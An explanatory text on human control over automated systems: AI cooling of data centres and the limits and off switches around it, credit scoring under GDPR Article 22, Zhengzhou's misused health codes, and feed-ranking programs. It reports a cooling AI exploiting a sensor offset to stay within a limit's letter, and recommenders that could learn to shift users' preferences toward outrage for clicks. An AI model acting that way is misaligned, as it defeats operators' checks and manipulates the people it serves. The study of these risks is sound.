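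Next, the program drops every combination that might break a limit. As a safety margin, it adds the standard deviation of the networks' predictions to their average. Suppose a water temperature has a limit of 45°F (7.2°C), and the networks predict 44.6°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5°F. The sum is 45.1°F, so the program rejects the combination even though the average prediction is within the limit. From the remaining combinations, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of rounds, it gathers data by trying a promising combination that it is unsure about.

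In Google's data centres, the AI runs in the cloud and checks its choice against limits the operators have written. The local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Five minutes later, the next snapshot records the effects.

Operators can switch the plant from AI mode back to its ordinary rules at any time, and it switches back automatically if the AI breaks a safety limit. At Luo and colleagues' sites, the rules ran the plant by default, and the AI's settings took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. The building's control system took over again if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce any settings. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

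### Learning what the settings do

Early versions of Luo and colleagues' networks predicted energy use well without using the settings. The old rules had kept many settings the same throughout the records, so the networks could predict energy use from the other measurements. Such a network is useless for choosing settings. The engineers therefore tested whether a network's predictions changed in the right direction when they altered one setting, such as the number of chillers running at low load. They also eventually trained the networks only on data from the AI's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from operation under the old rules.

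Google's researchers had faced the same problem on a server floor. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of a program that sets fan speeds and water valves. The program uses a simple linear model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and plans again 30 seconds later. To learn the model, it varied the fans and valves at random for three hours, within safe ranges and with a cap on each change. The researchers also trained a model on a week of ordinary records, which was 56 times as much data, but running the floor with that model cost about 7% more under comparable conditions.

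Both programs keep learning while they run. If an electrician reversed the effect of one setting, they would probably adjust after enough new data, which an ordinary thermostat would never do. By Kenton and colleagues' test, they have a better claim to be agents than the thermostat does. But the safety checks might well return the plant to rule-based control before the AI had learned anything. Neither program could adopt a goal other than the one its engineers gave it.

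### How much energy it saves

Gamble and Gao reported that direct control was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline at launch and around 30% more efficient nine months later. They measured energy per unit of cooling, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 40% reported in 2016. They also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability.

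Luo and colleagues ran a more careful comparison. The AI and the rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the limits about as often. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so savings against an average plant might be larger. The AI did best in cool weather and at low load, because it had fewer choices when the equipment was running near its maximum.

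For the server floor, Lazic and colleagues estimated a potential saving of about 9% of cooling costs, but they based this on short runs and called for longer experiments. All these figures come from the companies that built the systems. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such savings are not always comparable and may be of little use for predicting results at another site.

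### Who decides what

The next table divides up the decisions in Luo and colleagues' experiments, with the ranges from one of the two sites.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Water temperature for each chiller, 40–52°F (4–11°C) | the AI |
| Flow of water between chillers and towers, 700–5,400 gallons a minute | the AI |
| How many pumps and towers run | the AI |
| How many chillers run | a rule that the engineers wrote by hand |
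| What to minimise (energy use) | the engineers |
| Which limits apply | the engineers, Trane and the facility managers |
| Whether the AI runs | Trane's operator switches it on; Trane or the engineers can switch it off |

The AI has a lot of freedom within these limits. At one of the sites, it chose a lower temperature for the water from the cooling towers than the rules would have set. The towers used more electricity as a result, but the chillers saved more than that. In Google's data centres, the AI used winter weather to make colder water, which surprised an operator who had worked with it extensively. Neither discovery changed the AI's goal or the kinds of action it could take.

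Setting the limits was difficult because facility managers, who can easily tell whether a particular situation is wrong, had never had to list every such situation in advance. They and the engineers came up with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the measurements. Some combinations of these left the AI with no permitted action. Other limits prevented it from doing things that were routine under the old rules, and some were so tight that the old rules violated them too. The engineers found these mistakes partly by comparing the AI's decisions with the old rules' decisions, and then revised the limits with Trane.

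A limit also applies to a sensor's reading, which may be wrong. In one case, the main water supply had a limit of 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply. The AI learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and stay within the rules, because the main sensor then showed 45°F. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been outside the limit even though the reading was within it, which is the same mistake a thermostat makes when its sensor is bad.

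### What operators allow in 2025 and 2026

Direct control has spread more slowly than the early results might suggest. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) reports an Uptime Institute survey in which 630 respondents were asked which operational decisions they would leave to a properly trained AI. 73% would let it analyse sensor data or alarms, but only 35% would let it control equipment and 14% would let it change equipment configuration. Techstrong IT's *Survey Enterprise IT Shifts Off Premises as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026) describes the same gap in the following year's survey. The share of operators who thought AI improved efficiency had also fallen, from 58% to 52%.

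Operators that do allow direct control limit it. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes how Equinix, which runs data centres for other companies, uses reinforcement learning to make small changes to airflow, with guardrails that keep the changes within safe operating ranges. In June 2026 the software company FLUIX (2026) announced that its AI had taken direct control of cooling at TenHats, a data centre in Tennessee, within limits that the operators set. FLUIX claims that the site never broke its service commitments over several months, but this claim comes from a vendor's press release, which is weaker evidence than an alternating-day trial. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a few other installations, including one that manages cooling at sites of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS. *Artificial Intelligence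 for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) nevertheless concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the development of algorithms.

An operator can also grant permission in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes training the AI in simulation, testing it with real hardware, running it in "shadow mode" at a live site, and finally letting it control the equipment. In shadow mode, the AI makes decisions from real sensor data, but the software only records them so that operators can compare them with what the existing controls did. Shadow mode gives operators evidence about the AI's choices before those choices can do any damage, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to them.

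Companies that own power plants use AI for operations, predictive maintenance and bidding into electricity markets, according to a legal briefing from Mondaq (2026). The briefing recommends keeping a person in the loop for safety-critical decisions.

### An override that nobody can use

Gamble and Gao write that Google's operators "are always in control". The operators have the right to overrule the AI and a working way to switch it off. To be in control, they also need to recognise when to step in and be able to handle what happens afterwards.

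*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), explains why both are hard. It describes factories and power stations whose designers had automated the normal running and left people to watch for trouble and take over when it came. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. Operators who only watch lose this skill, which they will need when something has already gone wrong. They also lose track of the state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have time to do.

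Watching is itself difficult. Even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Managers may require a written log, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, its operators can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An operator who saw the AI set a chiller to 47°F against a limit of 45°F would have to know about the sensor error to tell good compensation from a mistake, and would have only five minutes before the next decision.

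Bainbridge's remedies were automatic alarms, regular practice on simulators and, where possible, a short period of manual control in every shift. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, whose skills the next generation won't have. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Data-centre managers have begun to worry about this. According to Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026), 40% of them expect AI to reduce human error, down 11 percentage points in a year. That figure doesn't measure any loss of skill.

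The objection is weaker for cooling than for the plants Bainbridge had in mind. When an operator at Google leaves AI mode, the older automatic rules take over, so nobody has to turn valves by hand. Vigilent, which has sold cooling software since 2008, has a cruder fallback that switches the plant to full cooling if the AI has a problem. This wastes electricity but keeps the computers cool. Operators need the lost skills only if the fallback also fails or no longer suits the plant. It can gradually become unsuitable as new equipment arrives and nobody updates the rarely used rules.

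### Switching off and carrying on

Being able to switch a system off is different from being able to carry on without it. Bainbridge distinguished processes that people can simply shut down from those they have to stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. A data centre needs cooling whenever its computers are running, so it can do without its AI only for as long as the rules work.

Savings can make an operator dependent on the AI even if the fallback works perfectly. FLUIX advertises the electricity its system saves as power the customer was already paying for and can now use. Suppose a data centre has a 10 MW supply. Its computers use 8 MW, and cooling them under the old rules takes 2 MW. The AI cuts cooling energy by 30%, to 1.4 MW, so the owner adds computers until they use 8.5 MW. Cooling now takes about 1.5 MW with the AI, which keeps the total just within the supply. Under the old rules,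 cooling would take about 2.1 MW, bringing the total to 10.6 MW. The off switch still works, but anyone who leaves the AI off for long now has to shut down some of the computers.

Chin and colleagues define control separately for each goal. Before the expansion, either the AI or the rules could keep all the computers cool. Afterwards, only the AI can. The owner is still in control of that goal as long as the AI works, and nobody has given the AI any new permission, but the owner no longer has an alternative. A company can avoid this by keeping enough spare power for the old rules, though it then gives up some of the savings. It can also check whether the fallback still works by running the plant on it regularly, as Luo and colleagues did every other day for their experiment.

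Uptime Institute's *AI and cooling* (2025) describes a trend, led by cooling, towards "dark" data centres with no staff on site. A remote operator can still press the off switch at such a site but can't open a stuck valve.

### Who answers for a broken reliability rule

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation administers mandatory standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them. According to Mondaq's briefing, power generators have to comply with these standards and face substantial penalties for violations, even unintentional ones. The standards also cover the companies that operate the transmission grid. It is still unclear whether a company faces the same enforcement when a violation results from an AI's decision as when it results from a person's. The standards don't impose strict liability in the traditional sense,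 but because unintentional violations can be penalised, a company may not avoid a penalty just by showing that nobody intended what the software did.

Intent can still affect the penalty, since the factors in the penalty guidelines include whether managers were involved in an intentional violation or tried to conceal one. Other factors are whether the company reported the violation itself, cooperated and had a compliance programme. The cybersecurity standards also require strict management of changes to critical systems, which may be hard to reconcile with an AI that engineers update often. Luo and colleagues, for example, retrained theirs every day.

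People who suffer losses may also sue if an AI contributes to a power failure or damages equipment. Mondaq lists three possible grounds: a defective product, which would make the software's vendor liable; negligent testing or oversight by the generating company; and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In each case the defendant is a company, so responsibility stays with people and their organisations even where an operator had no realistic chance of catching the AI's mistake in time.

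As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry, which asked electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. Standard liability and property insurance may also exclude losses that AI causes.

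## Credit scores and health codes: automated decisions about access

While a cooling program acts on pumps and valves, other programs affect people directly by determining who gets a loan, a phone contract or entry to a building. People turned away by a program may want to know who made the decision, why, and who can change it. In Germany, a woman who couldn't get a loan spent years in a dispute over whether a credit agency or the lender had made the decision. In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, officials kept protesters away by using an app meant to contain Covid.

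### How a score reaches a bank

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about how creditworthy consumers are. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, described its method in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023). SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has behaved. The result is a *score*, the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan. SCHUFA sends the score to the bank, which accepts or refuses the loan application.

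Suppose an applicant resembles 10,000 earlier borrowers, of whom 9,200 repaid, so the applicant's score is 92%. If the bank lends only to people who score 95% or more, it refuses the applicant. Even if the prediction is perfectly accurate for the group, 92 out of every 100 people the bank refuses with this score would have repaid.

The bank uses the score to keep its losses down. If too many borrowers default, its managers raise the minimum score, and if they want more business, they lower it. This is a slow control loop in which the managers set the goal and the score is the sensor. The scoring formula doesn't hold anything steady. It also fails the test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the thermostat, because if a bank misread the scale and lent only to people with the lowest scores, the formula would still produce the same scores.

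The feedback in this loop is incomplete because the bank only learns whether the people it lends to repay. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank lends to 900 of them, and 27 default. The bank can see its default rate, 3%, and which loans it should have refused. If the 100 people it refused had an average score of 85%, and the scores are accurate, about 85 of them would have repaid, but the bank's records can't show which ones.

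### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when there is a decision, the decision rests "solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

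The CJEU reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so a company has to comply even if nobody complains. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

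The word "solely" in Article 22 is hard to apply when two companies are involved. The credit agency can argue that it only supplies information, and the bank can argue that its decision isn't solely automated because an employee looked at the score and signed the refusal. If both arguments succeed, Article 22 applies to neither company, even though the score determined the outcome.

### When producing the score is the decision

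The woman in the German case, whom the court papers call OQ, failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

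OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and he rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself count as an automated decision. The CJEU answered more than five years after her first complaint. According to Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

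The CJEU considered the three conditions in order. The regulation doesn't define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly, and the court held that it can include calculating the probability that somebody will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan to a consumer whose score is too low. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is "in itself" a decision under Article 22.

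The court also considered what would happen if it treated the score as preparation and only the bank's refusal as a decision. In that case, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could perhaps demand an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Under the judgment, agencies can still produce credit scores, but an agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores needs one of the three exceptions. SCHUFA's likely exception was a German law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was adequate, because the law regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU added that a national law can't authorise scoring that violates the rest of the GDPR.

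The ruling makes the legal status of a score depend on what other people do with it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. The first refuses everyone below 95%. The second also interviews applicants, looks at their bank statements and often lends to people below 95%. The first bank draws strongly on the score, and the second perhaps doesn't. SCHUFA's program is the same in both cases, so inspecting it wouldn't show whether it makes decisions. Somebody has to check how often the banks depart from its output.

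The banks still had the right to decide but hardly used it, so SCHUFA was in effect making the decisions while denying responsibility for them. The score gained this authority as banks followed it in one application after another, without anyone explicitly granting it. The ruling makes SCHUFA answerable for decisions that banks have in practice left to it, though it does not return the choice to the banks.

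### What an explanation must contain

The court next had to decide how much the agency has to explain. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a blog about European law, describes the case, C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The assessment went against her even though her credit score was good.

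On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it used, so that people can tell which of their data went into the decision, as the news service MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. A company that considers part of this a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or a court, which will weigh the company's interests against the customer's. The company can't simply withhold the information, as SCHUFA had done with OQ.

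Handing over a complicated formula would not meet this standard. The judgment suggests that a company could instead tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she scored 92% and would have scored 96% without an unpaid bill from 2023. If she knows she paid the bill, she can then prove the agency wrong. Several hundred numerical weights would give her more information, but she probably wouldn't find the mistake from them.

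### Will Article 22 change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR makes an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, and a customer can currently argue that a decision doesn't qualify if an employee could have made it. One of the proposed changes would rule out this argument. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

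The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before the law changes. Early in 2026 the proposal seemed to be failing, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* noted that a first compromise draft left out the change to Article 22. But a later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, addresses this point in its preamble, which states that a company may automate a decision that a human could also have made.

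In June, two committees in Parliament published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists the changes that position would make, including to rules on cookies, research and cyber incident reporting, and doesn't mention Article 22. Negotiations can begin only when Parliament agrees its own position. Until the two institutions adopt an amendment, Article 22 applies as the court interpreted it in 2023.

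If the Commission's version becomes law, more companies will be able to automate decisions and offer human review afterwards to customers who ask for it. Customers' protection would then depend even more on whether the reviewers ever change a decision.

### How often do people overrule a recommendation?

Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily *automation bias*. To measure it, researchers need to know when the machine is wrong. A reviewer who agrees with the machine 98% of the time may not be paying attention, or the machine may nearly always be right.

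Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, solved this problem by planting errors. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a grade that the researchers said an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The percentages below show how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

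| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong grade more often than not, even though they had the X-ray and the training to read it. The study was small, and its share of wrong suggestions was higher than a hospital would knowingly accept, though more frequent errors should also have made the radiologists more suspicious.

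A newer experiment is closer to decisions about access. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job applicants for 16 occupations. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and varied whether names and memberships suggested that an applicant was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. A simulated AI recommended candidates, and in some rounds its recommendations favoured one of these groups. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose applicants from all the groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured a group, people did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

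The 90% is the highest figure, not an average, and nobody in the experiment got or lost a job. But the same kinds of people showed no preference for any group when they chose without the AI, so the biased recommendations must have changed their choices. If an employer had added these reviewers to correct a biased program, most of the bias would have remained, in decisions a person had approved.

It is less clear that people defer to a score because it comes from a machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and then 904 people, that compared advice from an algorithm with equivalent advice from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. Perhaps they defer to advice in general, and loan officers would also defer to a senior colleague's opinion if their bank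 used that instead of a score. But no senior colleague could give an opinion on every applicant in the country, whereas a mistake in a widely used score can affect many banks at once.

None of these experiments tested loan officers. The most relevant evidence about loan officers' decisions is the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses an applicant whose score is too low, though the finding doesn't show how many of those refusals were mistakes.

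### What a signature is worth

Suppose a bank's program refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and an employee has to sign each refusal. If the employee reverses 20, at least 80 of the mistakes remain, even if every reversal was right. The number of reversals is therefore an upper limit on the number of mistakes corrected. If only 15 of the 20 were right, the employee has corrected 15 mistakes and made 5 new ones, so 90 of the 1,000 decisions are still wrong.

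If only 5 of the 1,000 refusals were mistakes, even a perfect reviewer would reverse only 5, so a low number of reversals would be no cause for concern. To find out whether the program makes few mistakes or the employee is missing them, a bank can do as Dratsch and colleagues did and mix in some cases whose right answer it already knows, including some that the program got wrong. It then counts how many of these errors the employee catches.

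A loan officer may have even less chance of catching mistakes than the radiologists had. An officer who signs 300 refusals in a four-hour morning has 48 seconds for each. More time wouldn't help much if the officer can see only the score, and the CJEU noted that banks generally don't have the information behind it. Officers also probably have an incentive to agree with the score. They are held responsible if they overrule a low score and the borrower defaults, but they will almost never find out that they wrongly refused a reliable borrower. And officers who have spent years only signing decisions may lose the ability to assess an application themselves, as operators of automated plants lose their manual skills.

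A signature has some value even if the person signing changes nothing, because it gives the applicant someone to write to and a court someone to question. But it can also do harm by making an automated decision look like a human one and so taking it outside Article 22. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which say that a company can't escape the article with a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA ruling closes part of the same loophole, because if producing the score is already the decision, a later signature at the bank doesn't make that decision human.

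### Red codes in Zhengzhou

During the Covid pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured code on their phones to enter many places. At the entrance to a shopping centre, for example, visitors scanned the venue's own code, and the app showed their colour. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, the colour determined access to public places and services, and the authorities gave a red code only to infected people and their close contacts.

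In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw cash. Depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money from the regulators. In June many of them found that their health codes had turned red. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported their complaints on 15 June. According to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, some arrived with green codes that turned red once someone had identified them as depositors with grievances. They then had to stay where they were.

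A week later, the city's discipline commission confirmed the depositors' account. Two senior members of Zhengzhou's Covid command had made the decision. One was a deputy head of the city party's politics and law committee, and the other led the local Communist Youth League. *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, in the state-run Global Times, describes who carried it out: an official responsible for "stability maintenance", another from the department that managed the health codes, and the deputy general manager of a local data company. They turned depositors' codes red when the depositors scanned venue codes in Zhengzhou.

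The commission counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them. The Star's *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reports thousands of codes, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain, particularly because the official figure comes from the city's own authorities.

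All five people, four officials and one company executive according to Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022), received disciplinary punishments. The journalist Phoebe Zhang reported that the Communist Party's own disciplinary enforcers carried out the investigation. In July, after the punishments, Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones.

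The affair was only partly automated. People chose the purpose, decided whom to target and arranged for the codes to change. The app then showed red at every entrance, and a guard at the door could not tell a false red code from a real one. It is less certain how the codes were changed. The 871 depositors outside the city suggest that software compared each scan with a list of the banks' customers and changed the code on a match, because an official checking cases one by one would have had little reason to stop someone hundreds of kilometres away. But staff could also have changed each code by hand as the scans came in.

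### The right to overrule and the ability to do it

The bank's loan officer has the right to depart from the score but lacks the information to do so with any confidence. The officials in Zhengzhou were able to change the codes, but they had no right to do it for this purpose, as even their own party's discipline commission found. Asking only whether there was "a human in the loop" would miss this difference, and it would miss the problem in Zhengzhou, where at least five people were in the loop and misused the codes themselves.

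Article 22 treats human intervention as a safeguard by letting a person who has been turned away demand that a human look at the case. But in Zhengzhou, depositors would have been better off if nobody had been able to override the app's official rule, which required an infection or a close contact for a red code. Human review protects people from a program's mistakes only if there are also checks on the reviewer, such as a requirement to record the reason for each change and a right to appeal to someone outside the department.

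The two systems also differ in how people gained power over the outcome. Nobody at SCHUFA needed to want OQ in particular to be refused a loan. The formula applied to everyone, and its influence came from thousands of routine refusals. The Zhengzhou app's influence also came from routine, since people were used to showing their codes and guards were used to acting on them. But that routine gave a great deal of power to whoever could change a code's colour. The officials didn't have to persuade the guards, or even tell them what was going on.

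The officials wanted to prevent protests, and the codes let them reliably stop individual people at particular doors. But hundreds of depositors still demonstrated outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou on 10 July 2022. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the officials controlled entry but only influenced the protest.

### Deleuze's electronic card

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze described a gate of this kind in his short 1990 essay *Postscript on the Societies of Control*. He argued that institutions such as prisons, schools and factories had governed people by enclosing them, and that they were giving way to a newer form of power that adjusted what people could do as they moved about. He borrowed an example from his co-author Félix Guattari, who had imagined a city where people use an electronic card to raise a barrier and leave their flat, street or neighbourhood. The barrier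 might refuse the same card on some days or at certain hours. Deleuze wrote that "what counts is not the barrier but the computer that tracks each person's position".

The example fits Zhengzhou well, though it was written three decades earlier. A depositor's phone opened doors in the morning but not in the afternoon, although the doors, the guards and the depositor's health were the same. Unlike a locked gate, which visibly stops everyone, a change in a database can stop 1,317 people while the rest of the city walks through, so those who get through may never learn that anybody was stopped.

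Deleuze also wrote that this form of power turns individuals into "dividuals", people divided up into data. This describes the credit score well, because SCHUFA only had to match some of OQ's characteristics to a group, without forming an opinion of her as a person.

But his remark about the computer leaves out whoever gives it instructions. The essay's image has only a card, a barrier and a computer. The computer in Zhengzhou mattered because two officials could have it changed, and they did so for a reason unrelated to its purpose. Someone who relied on the essay's image might study the app's software closely and never ask who had permission to edit the codes. The image also leaves out people like OQ, who had no power over a computer but could take the company that ran it to court.

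The computer also did not need to track anyone's position. It turned 871 people's codes red as if they had been in Zhengzhou, when they had only scanned a picture of a code while they were somewhere else. A system with false information about where people are can still keep them out effectively, as long as the guards at the door accept its result.

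## Social media feeds: influence on people and control over them

Unlike the health codes in Zhengzhou, which stopped people at a door, a social media feed only ranks posts, and people can scroll past any of them. But the ranking affects what they read every day, and critics of the platforms worry that it also affects what they want and believe. If it does, a program that can only rank posts may have more power over a society than one that runs a cooling system or assigns credit scores.

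### How a feed puts posts in order

When someone opens the app, a ranking program gathers *candidates*, say several hundred recent posts from accounts she follows and from strangers. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results into a score, and shows the posts with the highest scores first.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 10, 20 |
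|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.115 | 0.30 |
| An angry post about a politician | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The photo ranks first when the weights are equal, but giving comments and shares more weight puts the angry post first, even though the predictions haven't changed. The program is a narrow optimiser that learns to make these predictions from people's past behaviour. The company's engineers and managers choose the weights, and the company's owner can overrule them.

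Platforms choose posts largely by the engagement they expect each to get, such as views, clicks and watch time, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The effect is visible on X (formerly Twitter), which offers both an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed that shows the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the same users would see in each. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed.

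People may react to a post without being glad they saw it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based ranking selected for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content but risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from their own side.

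### How a ranking program could change its users

A program that aims at clicks can find posts that suit people better, or it can change people so that they click more. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) named the general problem, which is that a program's output can change the data it later receives and the people it serves. In the paper's example, designers measure how accurately a recommender predicts clicks. They want it to learn what users like, but it could also do well by making users more predictable. The paper calls this incentive *hidden* as long as the program behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and warns that a different training method could reveal it.

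Rewarding a program for clicks over a longer period is one way this could happen. Suppose a feed shows Maria 100 posts a day, either all about cooking or all about political outrage. She always clicks on 30 of the cooking posts. At first she clicks on 20 of the outrage posts, but each day of outrage gets her more involved and adds 2 clicks to the next day's total, up to a maximum of 50.

| Days counted | Clicks if the feed always shows cooking | Clicks if it always shows outrage |
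|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 7 | 210 | 182 |
| 11 | 330 | 330 |
| 30 | 900 | 1,260 |

A program that maximises today's clicks shows Maria cooking posts every day, because it expects 30 clicks from them and only 20 from outrage posts. A program that maximises clicks over 30 days shows her outrage posts from the start. It gets fewer clicks a day for the first five days, but its total catches up by day 11 and is 40% higher by the end of the month. It doesn't need any concept of taste to do this. It could learn from other users' records alone that people who happened to see a lot of outrage click more later on.

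The daily program can also change Maria, but only by accident. If she had clicked on 31 outrage posts at the start, it would have shown her outrage every day, and her taste for it would have grown. If outrage bored people instead of drawing them in, the 30-day program would learn to show Maria cooking, while the daily program would still choose whatever got the most clicks that morning. By the test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the thermostat, only the 30-day program, together with its training, is an agent with respect to Maria's tastes.

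*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) compares two such recommenders on simulated users, one of which was penalised for shifting the users' preferences. The unpenalised recommender scored higher when judged by the preferences users had at the time of each recommendation (7.49 against 5.28). It scored lower when judged by the preferences users started with (−0.08 against 6.21) or by those they would have developed under random recommendations (−1.09 against 4.57). A company that measured only current satisfaction would have picked the recommender that changed its users more.

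Real people may not change as they do in these models. Optimising over a longer period can also make a program better for its users. Misleading headlines get clicks today, but if they drive people off the platform within a month, a program that counts clicks over the whole month will learn to avoid them.

Field experiments since then have tested whether a different ranking changes people at all, which is one part of the mechanism. They compare one ranking with another, so they can't show whether a platform's program has learned to change its users because this brings more clicks.

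### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Several of the experiments measure *affective polarisation*, the hostility between supporters of opposing parties. Researchers usually ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta to change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some of them chronological feeds, and these users spent much less time on the platforms (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). The researchers had also expected them to become less polarised, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. But their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change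 significantly over three months, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, published by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

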